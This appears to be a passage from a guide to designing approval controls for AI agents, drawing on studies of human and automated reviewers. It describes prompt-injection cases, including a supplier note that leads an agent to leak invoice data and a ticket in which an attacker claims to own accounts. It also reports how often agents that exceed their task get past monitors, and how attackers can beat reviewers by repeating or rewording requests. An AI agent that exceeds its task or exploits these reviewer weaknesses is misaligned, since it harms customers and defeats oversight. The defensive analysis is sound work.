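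Moderately reducing the number of prompts may not be enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a trip budget. People who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. For another group, a model cleared eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, to the person for a decision. These people approved 46% of the seven. Some approvals may have been real preferences, since nearly everyone was happy for the agent to phone the airport.

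The evidence shown to the reviewer makes a larger difference. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested requests much like those in a slow leak. Many of them look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In one, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. A supplier's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies the raw invoice rows into a file. It then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor, who is an approved recipient.

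Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, with one of four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact inputs of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
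| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The gain from the last screen over the log is uncertain, because the range of plausible differences includes zero. The larger drop, from 55% to about a quarter or a third, supports showing the reviewer the session's history. The volunteers knew their job was to judge requests, and half of those requests were unsafe. Reviewers at a support desk see far fewer attacks and may be less alert.

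Two other experiments measured whether people notice problems without being prompted. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people everyday tasks with a compromised agent, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) were often highly confident in an agent's code while missing its hidden defects. A budget stops the session even if nobody notices a problem. Li and colleagues conclude that a good warning interrupts the work and is easy to check. A budget stop with a clear log meets both conditions.

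Reviewers can still start approving out of habit. In the code reviews that Yu and colleagues followed, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between each person's earlier and later reviews. Reviewers' comments fell by 22% from their first tenth of reviews to their last. The agents may have improved over those seven months, which would justify some of the change. But reviewers who became more lenient also tended to comment less, which is consistent with reading less closely.

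NVIDIA warns of the same habit and recommends reserving manual approval for unusual cases so that people see fewer requests. Setting the budget at the 99.5th percentile also reduces the number of requests. If five colleagues share ten escalations a day, each reviews two.

The owner can test whether those colleagues are checking requests properly. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) suggests recording how long approvals take and how many requests reviewers reject, and planting wrong requests that the software blocks before they take effect. For the support desk, a planted case might be a simple address change with 25 lookups of unrelated customers. If reviewers catch all 20 of 20 planted cases, the owner can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 14% of such cases.

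### How well automated reviewers do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published error rates for their automated reviewers.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Invented cases in which the agent exceeds its task | 9.7% |
| OpenAI | Invented prompt injections that steal data or run code | 0.7% |
| Anthropic | 52 real cases in which the agent exceeded its task | 17% |
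| Anthropic | 1,000 invented attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic | Dangerous commands from the experiment with paid testers | 11% |

These reviewers rarely block legitimate work. Anthropic's reviewer blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. Its 17% miss rate rests on only about nine missed cases, but Anthropic calls it "the honest number" because it comes from actions the agent really tried.

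Anthropic also paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of several models. With OpenAI's reviewer, the attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 5.8% of the time, compared with 19% when the agent had full access. None succeeded against three Claude models with Anthropic's reviewer, but that is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the attacks succeeded less than 0.1% of the time on average without it. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

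The tests covered whether an action was dangerous. A request for a 26th lookup is different because the action is permitted and only the amount is in doubt. Anthropic's reviewer seems weakest in cases like this. In most of the misses the company examined, the reviewer detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one.

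Anthropic's design also assumes that the user is trustworthy. The reviewer reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the software removes the agent's explanations and the results of its calls. This prevents a compromised agent from justifying its calls to the reviewer and keeps out most injected text. But a support agent's "user" is whoever wrote the ticket. An attacker could claim in the ticket to own all 40 accounts, and the reviewer would treat this as the user's wishes. At a support desk, the reviewer should take the task from the company's own records.

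Repeated requests add to the risk. If a reviewer wrongly approves 5.7% of harmful requests and each attempt is independent, an attacker has a 16% chance of succeeding within three tries and a 69% chance within 20. A consistent reviewer can make this worse, since wording that misleads the reviewer in one session will probably work in many others. The enforcement point should therefore allow only one or two requests per session.

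A reviewer's approval rate can be used to estimate how many records a compromised agent could retrieve. Suppose each grant allows five lookups and the session ends at the first refusal. If the reviewer approves a share *a* of harmful requests, the agent gets *a* / (1 − *a*) grants on average, which allow 5*a* / (1 − *a*) lookups.

| Reviewer | Harmful requests approved | Average extra records lost |
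|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's automated reviewer | 11% | 0.6 |
| Volunteers who saw the combined effect | 24.2% | 1.6 |
| Volunteers who saw a short description | 55% | 6 |
| Paid testers, all sessions | 86.4% | 32 |
| Paid testers after 50 or more prompts | 95% | 95 |

The figures come from different tasks and assume independent decisions, so they only illustrate the scale. They suggest that a tired person with a bare prompt is a worse judge than a good automated reviewer. But an average doesn't limit how many grants a particular attacker can get. An attacker can keep getting them by finding wording that always works on the automated reviewer, or a colleague who always clicks "approve".

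Trębacz and colleagues write that their system "should not be treated as a guarantee of security", because testers had misled it into approving commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Designs that keep the bound

An owner can combine automatic and human decisions. What matters for the bound is the most lookups that any sequence of decisions can allow.

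| How the cap of 25 can rise | Most lookups in one session |
|---|---|
| Software raises it at every hit | No limit |
| An automated reviewer approves any number of increases | No limit |
| A person approves any number of increases | No limit except the person's judgement |
| An automated reviewer can only refuse, and a person approves at most two increases of 5 | 35 |
| Software makes at most two increases of 5, agreed in advance | 35 |

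The third row shows that requiring a person's approval doesn't by itself restore a firm limit. The owner should also cap the calls anyone at the desk can grant in one session, and the enforcement point should refuse anything beyond that cap. For sensitive files, NVIDIA similarly recommends company-wide prohibitions that no individual approval can override. If a ticket needs more than 35 lookups, a colleague can finish it by hand.

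**An automated reviewer that can only refuse** cannot weaken the bound, because its mistakes never add calls. It reads each request first, refuses the obvious cases, such as a run of consecutive customer numbers, and passes the rest to a person. In Anthropic's experiment, the software blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and people caught six of those it allowed. Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, compared with 13.6% for people alone. The gain could be smaller if human reviewers assume that anything the software passes is safe.

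The reviewing model should refuse suspicious requests outright. In Yan's study, the model only passed them on to people, who approved almost half. A wrong refusal would delay an honest customer, because a colleague would have to take over the ticket. This design also doesn't help at night, when nobody is there to approve the requests the model doesn't refuse.

**Small increases agreed in advance** help at night. If the owner lets the software add five lookups when a session reaches 25 and five more at 30, up to a limit of 35, the business customer with 30 linked accounts gets an answer without waiting. A compromised agent also gets the ten extra lookups, so for security purposes the budget is 35. As with a person's grant, each increase has to cancel one unused search of old tickets to stay within the tolerable loss.

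Each increase gives the software a chance to alert a colleague, slow the agent down, or withdraw the email tool until someone has looked. The software can also ask an automated reviewer whether to allow the increase. Even if the reviewer is always wrong, the ceiling limits the additional exposure to ten records per session, so an owner who wants fast decisions around the clock can safely use automatic approval.

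**Two approvers** suit tools whose first call can do serious harm, such as releasing a payment. These tools have a budget of zero, so each approval should allow one exact call. If each approver independently lets through 24.2% of unsafe requests, 5.9% get past both, but this rises to 75% if each lets through 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did. In practice, approvers see the same screen and each may rely on the other to check, so their decisions are not independent. The second approver should decide without seeing the first decision and use different evidence, for example by phoning the supplier on a number from the company's own files.
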